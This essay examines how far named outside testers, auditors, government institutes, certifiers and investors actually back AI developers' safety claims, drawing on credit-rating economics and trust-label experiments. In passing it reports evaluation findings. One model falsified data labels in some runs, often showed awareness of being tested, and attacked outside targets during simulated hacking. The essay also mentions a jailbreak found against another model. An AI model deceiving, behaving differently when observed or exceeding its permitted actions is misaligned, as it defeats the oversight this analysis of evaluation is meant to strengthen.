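# Borrowed credibility in AI safety claims: what partners, auditors and institutes add

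## What an outside name adds to a safety claim

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually publish safety claims alongside them, such as that a model gives a novice little help with building a weapon or that it rarely deceives its users. To support these claims, they often point to outside bodies, including private testing groups, government institutes, certifiers, universities and investors. Borrowed credibility is the trust a claim gains from its link to a respected outside body, whether or not that body checked the claim. An endorsement is any public sign of that link, from a signed audit opinion to a logo on a web page. Scrutiny is an examination that could have found the claim false, and whose result someone could have reported if it had. Readers may be unable to tell from an endorsement how much scrutiny, if any, lies behind it.

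Most such endorsements appear in a system card, the document about tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Google calls this a "model card", which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as a simple, structured overview of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Google also publishes longer safety reports for its strongest models.

One of those reports, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), accompanied the model in November 2025. The company wrote that it works with "a set of specialist independent groups", which it picks for their expertise and which choose their own methods. For chemical and biological risks, "third party evaluator(s)" ran a red-teaming exercise, in which experts play the attacker and try to draw dangerous help out of the model. They found that the model might save time for technically trained users, and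 that it gave other people minimal and sometimes negative help. For radiological and nuclear risks, the outside testers rated its misuse potential "moderate" on a four-step scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google judged both results consistent with its own. In these passages it did not name the testers, make clear whether there was more than one, or describe what they could examine and for how long. They tested a similar earlier version of the model, though Google reported no material change in capability between that version and the final one.

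OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments, and for two of those days it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, 50.6% of Astra's samples contained remarks showing awareness of being tested. OpenAI published Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

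The second passage is less reassuring but far more useful, because a reader can see who looked, at what, for how long, and how much weight the tester gives the result. Apollo did not necessarily do better work. Google's testers may have spent months on Gemini 3 Pro, but a reader cannot tell from those passages. The same Google report does name Panoplia Laboratories, which it credits with a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI products at MIT, notes a similar gap for the Gemini app, where Google mentioned outside red-teamers without naming them. These examples are from 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing and on work with other third parties.

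### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Much of the evidence behind a safety claim is not public, some of it for good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, argued that openness alone is not enough to decide whom to trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Several of its authors work at organisations that carry out such audits and so have a stake in demand for them, but their premise is hard to dispute.

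In supervised tests, the model Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working attacks on each. OpenAI withheld the product names and the details because publishing them could expose unrepaired systems. It also released only a summary of its internal report on safeguards. Ordinary users cannot make up for the missing information by running their own tests, because some of the most informative tests use a "helpful-only" model, a version trained by the developer to answer any request, including harmful ones.

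Test results can also be hard to interpret. On an OpenAI test that involves finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI compared this with 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The result might be alarming, or it might mean that the test has become too easy to be informative. OpenAI suspects the test is too easy and is considering retiring it. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory has no good way to choose between these interpretations.

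Readers have reason to doubt a developer's own safety claims because the developer wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. So readers turn to third parties. But an outside tester who sees secret material has normally promised not to disclose it, so readers can't check the tester's work. Often they have only the tester's name and a short summary to go on.

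### What developers ask outside bodies to do

"External testing" covers very different jobs, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts by purpose. In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own tests and reasoning by re-running an evaluation or reviewing its design. In robustness testing, they test the model with their own methods or attack its safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer skills or staff that it lacks, work the Forum describes as "less about evaluating claims". Only the first two test whether the developer's conclusion is right.

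An evaluator is an outside body, such as Apollo or the security company Irregular, that tests a model or reviews a developer's risk assessment, with or without a formal standard. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for its predecessor. Irregular was measuring how dangerous the model could be, and found it potentially more dangerous than its predecessor, but a reader who learns only that Irregular "tested" Astra may well assume that Irregular found it safe. Some evaluators accept payment for this work and others refuse it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its third-party assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the result.

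Some outside evaluators review a developer's tests without running any themselves. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous the model might become if someone retrained it for harm. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results over several weeks. The review added much more than the evaluators' names, because their comments changed the experiment and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

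The word "auditor" implies more, because an auditor checks claims or practices against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others may rely on. Most outside testing of AI does not meet that definition, since evaluators report what they measured and leave the developer to draw the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues hold that full audits of leading AI developers do not yet exist, although they count the evaluator METR's review of a risk report from the developer Anthropic among the first to meet the lowest of their proposed standards. They also warn of an "expectations gap" like the one in accounting, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors see their task as more modest.

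Government institutes carry the authority of the state, so readers may easily mistake their involvement for official approval. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. The tests can address specific questions. For example, UK AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack outside targets. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This was a serious finding about one kind of behaviour, and the institute cautioned that it had tested "a small band of undesired behaviors".

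An institute's name can lend credibility to a safety claim even without any findings. In August 2025 British lawmakers complained that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a company spokesperson replied that UK AISI and other third parties had tested the model. The statement Fortune quoted named a respected tester but did not include its findings.

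A certifier checks whether a product or organisation meets a published standard and, if it does, grants a certification mark (a seal or certificate). Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) lists certification of the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibility and procedures for handling risk. A company can have orderly procedures and still have a model that misbehaves, but a customer who sees the certificate next to a chatbot's name may assume that somebody tested the chatbot's answers.

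University researchers and expert advisers usually supply knowledge. For Astra, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the scores that should cause concern on three biology tests. An academic collaborator provided unpublished measurements of how bat coronaviruses enter cells, and 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop on threats and safeguards. This help probably improved the tests, but none of these people had to judge whether OpenAI had interpreted the results correctly. A phrase such as "developed with leading experts" can lead readers to think they did. Some outside experts do examine the model itself. For an earlier release, OpenAI had specialists test the model on their own biological scenarios and score how much it would help a novice, which is much closer to evaluation.

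Partners and investors are even further removed from the evidence. Google names the World Economic Forum and the Ad Council among its partners on AI responsibility in its update, but such a partnership need not involve examining any model. Investors back a company because they expect a return. Brundage and colleagues list investors among the parties who need better ways to verify safety claims, so an investor's backing is weak evidence that anyone has verified them.

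### How much an evaluator can see

Access means the systems, documents and staff that an evaluator may examine. With black-box access, the evaluator types requests and reads the replies, much as a customer would. Deeper access, sometimes called grey-box, may add the chain of thought, versions of the model without safeguards, or internal documents. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access, and that many had no more access than the public.

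Access to a model's reasoning can reverse the meaning of a result. If Apollo had seen only Astra's actions, it would have recorded that the model almost never falsified data. Astra's chain of thought gave reason to doubt that. Apollo lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

More access is not always better. The reviewers of gpt-oss needed records of the experiment more than they needed the model, and each extra person who handles sensitive material adds a risk of leaks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors the minimum access they need, which is sensible for security but lets the developer decide what the minimum is. Brundage and colleagues take the reader's perspective and define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The auditor relies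 heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest, which they consider not yet feasible.

### Four questions about any endorsement

Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and that its developer has named an outside body. For the flaw to reach a reader by way of that body, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

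1. Could the body see the problem?
2. Did it look?
3. Was it free to say so?
4. Did the developer report it faithfully?

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The chances multiply, so a flaw comes to light only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who initially thought a flaw as likely as not, and who then hears of no problem, should still put its probability at about 37%, assuming no false alarms. Four fairly good steps can therefore give rather weak reassurance.

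Whether an outside body could find a problem depends on its access and on which version it received. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Its authority therefore supports the claim that the jailbreak existed, but not OpenAI's claim to have fixed it.

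The scope of a check is the set of models, risks, dates and practices it covered. Outside testers have mostly studied what AI models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers have paid much less attention to how companies make safety decisions. A clean result on a bioweapons test doesn't show whether managers overrule their safety staff.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors. These require them to get written approval before publishing their work, and make the contract terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such review. Those reports show that assessors can publish, but not whether OpenAI has ever refused permission, because a refused report would leave no public trace.

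Readers can most easily judge whether a company has reported an evaluation faithfully when the evaluator is named, because they can look for the evaluator's own account or ask for one. The Astra card is a good example. OpenAI included Apollo's warning and UK AISI's finding about attacks on outside targets, though neither helps sell the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that the external evaluations "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. The testers may have thought exactly that, but they are not named, so readers cannot ask them.

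## Economic models of when an endorsement is informative

The approval of Google's unnamed testers should reassure people less the more readily those testers would have approved a false claim. An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

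Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no useful help with building a weapon, and a reader thinks the claim 60% likely to be true. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 40 are false. An evaluator approves 95% of the true ones, which makes 57, and 30% of the false ones, which makes 12. Since 57 of the 69 approved claims are true, an approval should lift the reader's probability from 0.60 to about 0.83. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

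odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for true claims ÷ approval rate for false claims)

Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by the ratio of the approval rates, about 3.2, gives odds of 4.75, or a probability of 0.83.

If the evaluator is more lenient and approves 90% of false claims, it passes 57 true claims and 36 false ones, so its approval raises the probability only from 0.60 to about 0.61. A reader learns almost nothing from that approval, even though the evaluator examines the claims and sometimes refuses. A tie that would exist whether or not the claim was true, such as an investment made before anyone had built the model, has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, so it leaves the probability at 0.60 no matter how distinguished the investor is.

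An approval is less informative if the developer was shopping, which means approaching several checkers and publishing only the most favourable result. If a developer goes to three evaluators like the first one, and their errors are independent, a false claim fails all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). About 66% of false claims win at least one approval, and so do nearly all true ones. A reader who sees the one published approval should put the probability that the claim is true no higher than 0.70. If the developer had committed to publishing all three results, and all three were favourable, that probability could have been 0.98.

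If the three evaluators use the same test and make mistakes on the same claims, the developer gains nothing by shopping among them, but three published approvals are also no more informative than one.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

The approval rates above are assumptions, but economists have modeled what a profit-maximizing certifier would choose to reveal. One well-known result comes from Lizzeri (1999), *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, which studied markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly and commits to a fee and a rule for what it will reveal. Lizzeri found that in a class of such markets the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Jeon and Lovo (2013),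 in their survey of the theory, *Credit Rating Industry*, describe the outcome more starkly, saying that every seller pays for a completely uninformative rating.

Sellers will pay for such a seal if buyers assume the worst about goods without one. Suppose that goods are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, evenly spread, and that the certifier gives its seal to all but the very worst. A good with the seal then sells for about 50, the average. Buyers who expect every decent seller to have the seal will pay almost nothing for a good without one. So even the owner of a good worth 100 will pay nearly 50 for the seal, and the certifier collects that fee from almost every seller. If it published each good's exact worth instead, owners of poor goods would sell without a certificate. Its most profitable fee would then be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so its income would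 average 12.5 per seller in the market.

Sellers need to pay for a seal only if buyers think worse of those without one. In *How to Sell Hard Information*, Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) asked how a certifier could secure its income whatever the market expected. They found that it would sell a deliberately noisy test with a continuous range of scores, and would always charge for disclosing the score but not necessarily for running the test. It would still take a significant share of the surplus, although the information has no social value in their model.

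Real certifiers often reveal less than they know. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep their exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a low-energy standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures for energy use and expected cost. AI developers could come under the same pressure as Lizzeri's sellers. Once customers and regulators expect every serious developer to name an outside tester, each developer has a reason to get one, whatever the test reveals.

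The result does not hold in every market. Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, studied a market where sellers choose the quality of their products. A certifier in that market improves buyers' information, which gives sellers a reason to raise quality, though by less than if buyers knew everything. This model seems closer to AI, since developers choose how much safety work to do.

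### How honest ratings become misleading

Much of the later theory concerns credit ratings, which agencies give to bonds and similar investments based on the risk of default. The company or institution selling the investment, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 how ratings can become too favourable even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, the issuer chooses which forecasts to publish, and some buyers don't take that selection into account.

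Suppose an asset deserves a score of 50 and each of three agencies is equally likely to score it 2 points too high or 2 points too low. The highest of the three scores averages 51.5. If the asset is so complex that the agencies err by 20 points instead, the highest score averages 65, even though the agencies are just as honest. Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why the upward bias appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex.

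AI safety evaluations are complex in the same way. Two competent teams may use different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power, and reach different answers. A developer that commissions many tests can choose among them, perhaps without thinking of this as shopping. It could give most space in the system card to the test it considers best designed, which may well be the one with the most favorable result. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many tests were run and how widely the results differed.

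### Trusting buyers and inflated ratings

In other models the rater itself can lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. The rater receives a private signal about it, which is correct with probability *e*, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes that rating. No issuer wants to buy a bad rating, so the rater earns its fee only by calling the investment good.

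Against the fee stands the risk of exposure. A bad investment defaults with probability *p*. After a default, investors in the model can tell whether the rater ignored its own signal, and if it did, they disregard its reports from then on. This costs it future profits worth *R*. A rater that has received a bad signal will therefore call the investment good whenever

fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

If a signal is right 90% of the time, the chance of default is 20% and future profits are $10 million, then the expected cost of lying is $1.8 million. Any higher fee makes lying worthwhile.

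How high the fee can go depends on the mix of buyers. Sophisticated buyers understand the rater's incentives, while trusting buyers take ratings at face value. The more trusting buyers there are, the more a good rating adds to the sale price and the more an issuer will pay for it. Widespread trust in a rater therefore helps make its ratings uninformative in this model, because the rater calls everything good once the fee passes the threshold. Sophisticated buyers then learn nothing from the rating, and trusting buyers overpay.

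Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more ratings inflation for large or repeat clients and in booms, when more buyers are trusting and failures are less likely to expose a lie. Researchers have since measured inflation in real ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, that the value of a rater's reputation varies with its fee income, the risk of default and competition for analysts. Competition for analysts has a clear counterpart in AI, where developers and outside evaluators recruit from the same small pool of skilled people.

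A second rater may not help, because an issuer with one good rating and one bad one can publish only the good one, and trusting buyers will not notice that the other is missing. For this reason, Bolton and colleagues found that two truthful raters serve the market worse than one truthful rater, though still better than one that inflates. Lizzeri's result about competition is more hopeful, but it assumes that buyers draw sensible conclusions from what a seller leaves out. Jeon and Lovo's survey found no clear answer in the theory on whether more competition among raters is good for society.

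In the model, two rules together produce the best possible outcome. The issuer must pay in advance, whatever the rating, so that the rater gains nothing by inflating it. Every rating the issuer pays for must also be published, which ends shopping. However, a rater with a guaranteed fee has little reason to spend money on accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues add that somebody has to supervise its methods. A trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested reforms of this kind in practice.

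OpenAI's policy of never tying assessors' pay to their results matches the first repair, though an assessor may still hope for another contract. OpenAI lacks the second repair, because its contracts require assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

### Would a respected body risk its name?

People who rely on an endorsement often reason that a respected body would never risk its name for one client. Rating agencies made the same argument in their defense after the financial crisis, and it has theoretical support. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* showed that reputation can ensure that ratings reflect sound assessments, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy.

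The argument holds only if at least three conditions are met: errors become visible, the public can blame the body for them, and no client, or group of clients with the same interests, can provide so much of the body's income that keeping them happy is worth more to it than its reputation.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models how a rater's sources of income affect its honesty. The public does not know whether the rater is committed to telling the truth or is an opportunist that will lie when lying pays, but it learns from how the rated products turn out. Reputation keeps an opportunist honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the opportunist is sometimes too lax at any level of reputation, and it inflates its ratings every time once its reputation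 is good enough.

A good reputation can, surprisingly, make ratings less reliable, and Bayes' rule offers one reason. Suppose that products approved by an honest rater fail 5% of the time and products approved by a lax one fail 20% of the time. If the public is 50% sure that a rater is honest, a single failure lowers that to 20%. If the public is 95% sure, the same failure lowers it only to 83%. The rater with the best reputation can therefore survive a mistake most easily, and it can also charge the most for its approval. A damaged reputation does not always lead to reform, either. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that when Standard & Poor's lost access to part of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, it eased its standards and won back some of the business.

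Some errors in AI quickly become visible to everyone, as when an evaluator vouches for a model's safeguards and strangers break them on the day of release. The reputation argument is fairly strong in these cases.

The deterrent is much weaker for rare harms. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of failure from 20% to 0.1% cuts the expected cost of lying from $1.8 million to $9,000. A catastrophe might ruin an evaluator that an ordinary failure would only embarrass, but the evaluator cannot lose more than everything it has, so the deterrent does not keep growing with the harm to other people. The deterrent is weaker still when the harm is far off. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues found that a rater tells the truth in the first period only if it gives the second period's profits at least as much weight as the first's. An evaluator that depends on this year's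 contracts may give less weight to what it would lose from a harm ten years away.

Concern for its reputation can even push an evaluator towards false reassurance. In Jeon and Lovo's model, a rater wants above all to look accurate but is unsure of its own information. If failure is very unlikely, this rater ignores warning signs and reports what most people already believe. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing some disaster, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of disaster is about 8%. An evaluator that still calls the model safe will be right about 92% of the time and its record will look excellent, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would want to know about the 8% risk.

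New evaluators also have difficulty proving their accuracy. If a young rating agency gives a truthful warning and investors heed it, the project never goes ahead and nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Jeon and Lovo use this to explain why honest newcomers struggle to displace established raters. An AI evaluator that persuades a developer to hold back a dangerous model would have the same difficulty showing that the model was dangerous.

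Blame is also hard to assign. By the time a harm occurs, the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards, and the person who misused it bears much of the responsibility. Careful evaluators also limit their conclusions, as Apollo did when it judged Astra's low rates of misbehaviour to be weak evidence either way. Apollo was right to do so, but no later event could prove such a cautious statement wrong. If a developer puts the evaluator's name next to a broader claim that turns out to be false, the evaluator can truthfully say it never made that claim.

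The condition about clients looks doubtful as well. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator funded by their fees will probably depend heavily on one or two of them. Government institutes and donor-funded evaluators avoid this problem, but they still need access, and when testing is voluntary the developer can refuse it next time. Developers may also know which evaluators are lenient. Jeon and Lovo describe a model of credit ratings in which a rater has two reputations, a strict one with the public and a lax one with issuers, who know the true quality of their own projects and can tell when a rating is too generous. AI developers can often make a similar judgment by comparing an evaluator's report with their own internal tests.

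None of this shows that AI evaluators are dishonest. Many of them probably chose the work because they worry about exactly these harms, and an evaluator committed to the truth reports truthfully whatever the incentives. But an opportunist can issue the same favourable reports, so readers can't tell the two apart from the reports alone. Publishing the methods helps because other experts can then spot careless work without waiting for a disaster, and a careless evaluator can lose its reputation within weeks.

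### Why criticism from a friendly body weighs more

A reader can learn more from bad news when it comes from a body with reasons to be kind. Suppose a friendly evaluator approves 99% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If the reader starts at 0.60, its approval raises the probability only to 0.65. But it refuses just 1% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a refusal lowers the probability to 0.07. A refusal from the stricter evaluator in the first example would lower it to about 0.10. The friendly evaluator's refusal is therefore slightly more informative than the strict one's, although its approval is far less so. This depends on its refusals being concentrated on false claims. If it refused 5% of all claims at random, a refusal would leave the probability at 0.60.

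*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) developed this idea for political advice, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to foreign policy. Myers argued that when an adviser who usually favours a kind of policy recommends against it, leaders learn of dangers that a neutral adviser could not reveal in the same way. Conversely, praise from a habitual critic of AI companies would be much stronger evidence of safety than praise from a partner.

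Newspaper readers seem to allow for a paper's bias. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements of Democratic candidates had less influence when they came from left-leaning newspapers than from neutral or right-leaning ones, and the reverse for Republicans. A Brown University summary, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), compares two endorsements in the contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The Dallas Morning News's endorsement of Bush, which surprised few people, persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore, which the researchers had given only a 35% chance, persuaded about 3%. These effects are small, and voters know far more about their local paper's leanings than most people know about the ties between an AI developer and its testers.

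Criticism therefore deserves extra weight only if somebody had a reason to want it kept quiet. A friendly evaluator risks little by making minor complaints, and they can make its praise look hard-won. Whether anyone had such a reason is harder to judge when the finding is about a dangerous capability. Irregular's report that Astra solved far more hacking challenges than its predecessor was bad news for safety, but a customer looking for a security tool could read it as an advertisement. The UK institute's finding that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets would be much harder to use that way.

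## Experiments on how labels and endorsements change trust

In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, inflated ratings are most profitable when many buyers take them at face value. Researchers can test whether people take endorsements of AI systems at face value by showing an endorsement to some participants and not others. Most have used certification labels, which are easy to include in a description of an AI system or leave out.

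### Labels on imaginary AI systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions.

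The same people gave both ratings in one 15-minute survey, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their scores to match. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though researchers with no other ties to it designed and analysed the study.

A year later, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found no such general effect of seals on participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

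The best newer evidence in favour of labels comes from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). They compared separate groups, so nobody rated the same system with and without a label. In the first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob, and a simple label raised their trust by almost one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a more detailed label with a small picture and a paragraph of text raised trust in the system's competence by 2.6 points, a very large effect.

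The third experiment tested the detailed label on 846 people who were broadly representative of the UK. The label raised trust in competence by only 0.8 points (about two-thirds of a standard deviation) and intention to use the system by 0.6. The researchers told the comparison group that its system had no label, which if anything should have widened the gap. The third result is probably the better guide, because the first two samples came from social media and consisted mostly of young people living in Germany.

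That experiment also tested how a label on one system affects trust in unlabelled ones. People who had already rated a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 0.3 points lower for competence than people who had rated only unlabelled systems, and they were less willing to use it. The certifier in Lizzeri's model depends on this reaction. However, the effect was small, and the researchers had pointed out the missing label, which a real developer is unlikely to do.

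Other recent results are less favourable. According to *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of an experiment with 436 people, a seal had no effect on trust, whereas explanations of the AI system improved people's understanding of it. The mixed results may reflect a "trust tipping point", discussed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), where a label helps a system that people doubt but adds nothing once they find it trustworthy enough. This would fit the Swiss survey, where the label helped most with high-stakes systems, which people trusted less at first. It fits the British experiment less well, because de Almeida and colleagues found no difference between high and low stakes.

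### Can people tell a strong certifier from a weak one?

When Scharowski and colleagues asked participants who should award a certification label for AI, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In separate interviews, people said that a certifier should have no financial ties to the companies it certifies.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much particular names affect people's preferences. They showed 3,000 US adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash from a photograph, and asked which visit they would prefer. The researchers varied six features of the visits at random to estimate each one's effect separately.

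| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance that a respondent chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
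| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Certification by the FDA, a federal regulator, had the same effect as certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group. The effect of certification by the local hospital was about a third smaller. Respondents may reasonably have assumed that the national bodies employ more experts. But Bracic and colleagues point out that a local check can show whether a system works where patients will encounter it, so the most famous certifier's check may not be the most relevant.

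Performance mattered more than any certifier's endorsement, but the researchers presented the performance as fact. In a real clinic, a patient would need someone to vouch for it and would still have to decide whom to believe.

Respondents knew the certifiers' names but not how either had tested the system. De Almeida and colleagues came closer to testing how people respond to information about the check itself. In their second experiment, the detailed label, which listed seven principles for trustworthy AI, raised trust by about half a point more than the simple label. Participants could see from the list what the certifier had checked for, but not how thoroughly. People may struggle to recognise a thorough check even when they want one. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted somebody to verify the AI system, yet understood verification seals less than any other kind.

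### How trust passes from a name to a product

One explanation for these effects is that people believe a claim more readily if its source seems expert and honest (source credibility). This would explain why a national body had more effect than a local hospital.

Another explanation is trust transfer, in which people who trust one party come to trust an unknown party linked with it. Scharowski and colleagues describe certifiers as possible "trust surrogates", because a person who can't judge an AI system can trust the certifier instead. Wischnewski and colleagues' result fits this explanation well, since the seal helped among people who already trusted its issuer. Transfer needs only a visible link, so a developer might gain trust from having a famous investor who has never made any claim about safety.

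A government institute's name may also reassure one part of the public much more than another. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 survey about an AI tool that detects a diabetic eye disease. After adjusting for other differences, the odds that Republicans called FDA approval important were less than half those for Democrats.

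A third possibility is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait affects people's judgement of others. In de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment, the label raised scores on a scale with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being" almost as much as it raised trust in competence. No certifier can establish that hiring software cares about anyone, but the same scale also covered integrity, which a certifier might reasonably assess, so this result is only suggestive. If halo effects occur, a reader who learns that a government institute tested a model's hacking skills may also think better of its medical advice.

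These experiments can't distinguish between the explanations, because each one predicts that a respected name will raise trust. A better test would use a label from an admired organization with no relevant expertise, such as a famous orchestra. If trust still rose, source credibility alone probably couldn't explain it.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

Developers and evaluators could disclose any payments between them and let readers adjust for possible bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how well people make such adjustments in an experiment with jars of coins. One participant, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned more for a more accurate guess of its value. Another, the adviser, examined the jar closely and suggested a value to the estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others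 if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators that their advisers earned more for high guesses.

Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest still discounted the advice too little, and advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator had been warned. Cain and colleagues explained that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once the conflict was disclosed, and also did so strategically, to offset the discount they expected. According to the summary in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), disclosure left estimators worse off because they expected a bias but badly underestimated its size.

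Suppose, for example, that a jar holds $18 (all numbers here are invented). Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $19. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the estimator takes off $4 and guesses $20. The estimator discounts the advice much more after disclosure, but the guess is off by $2 instead of $1.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* points out that the experiment gave advisers no reason to be honest. The effect could be weaker for an AI evaluator, who has a reputation to protect and colleagues who may notice exaggeration. Later experiments reproduced the effect when advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. When advisers can avoid it, disclosure gives them a reason to, because people follow advice more readily from someone who has no conflict to disclose. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can say so publicly,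 and disclosure rules would make doing so more valuable.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. A patient who learns that a doctor is paid to recruit for a drug trial may trust the doctor less but feel more obliged to join, since refusing would look like an accusation. Someone reading a system card at home is unlikely to feel this pressure.

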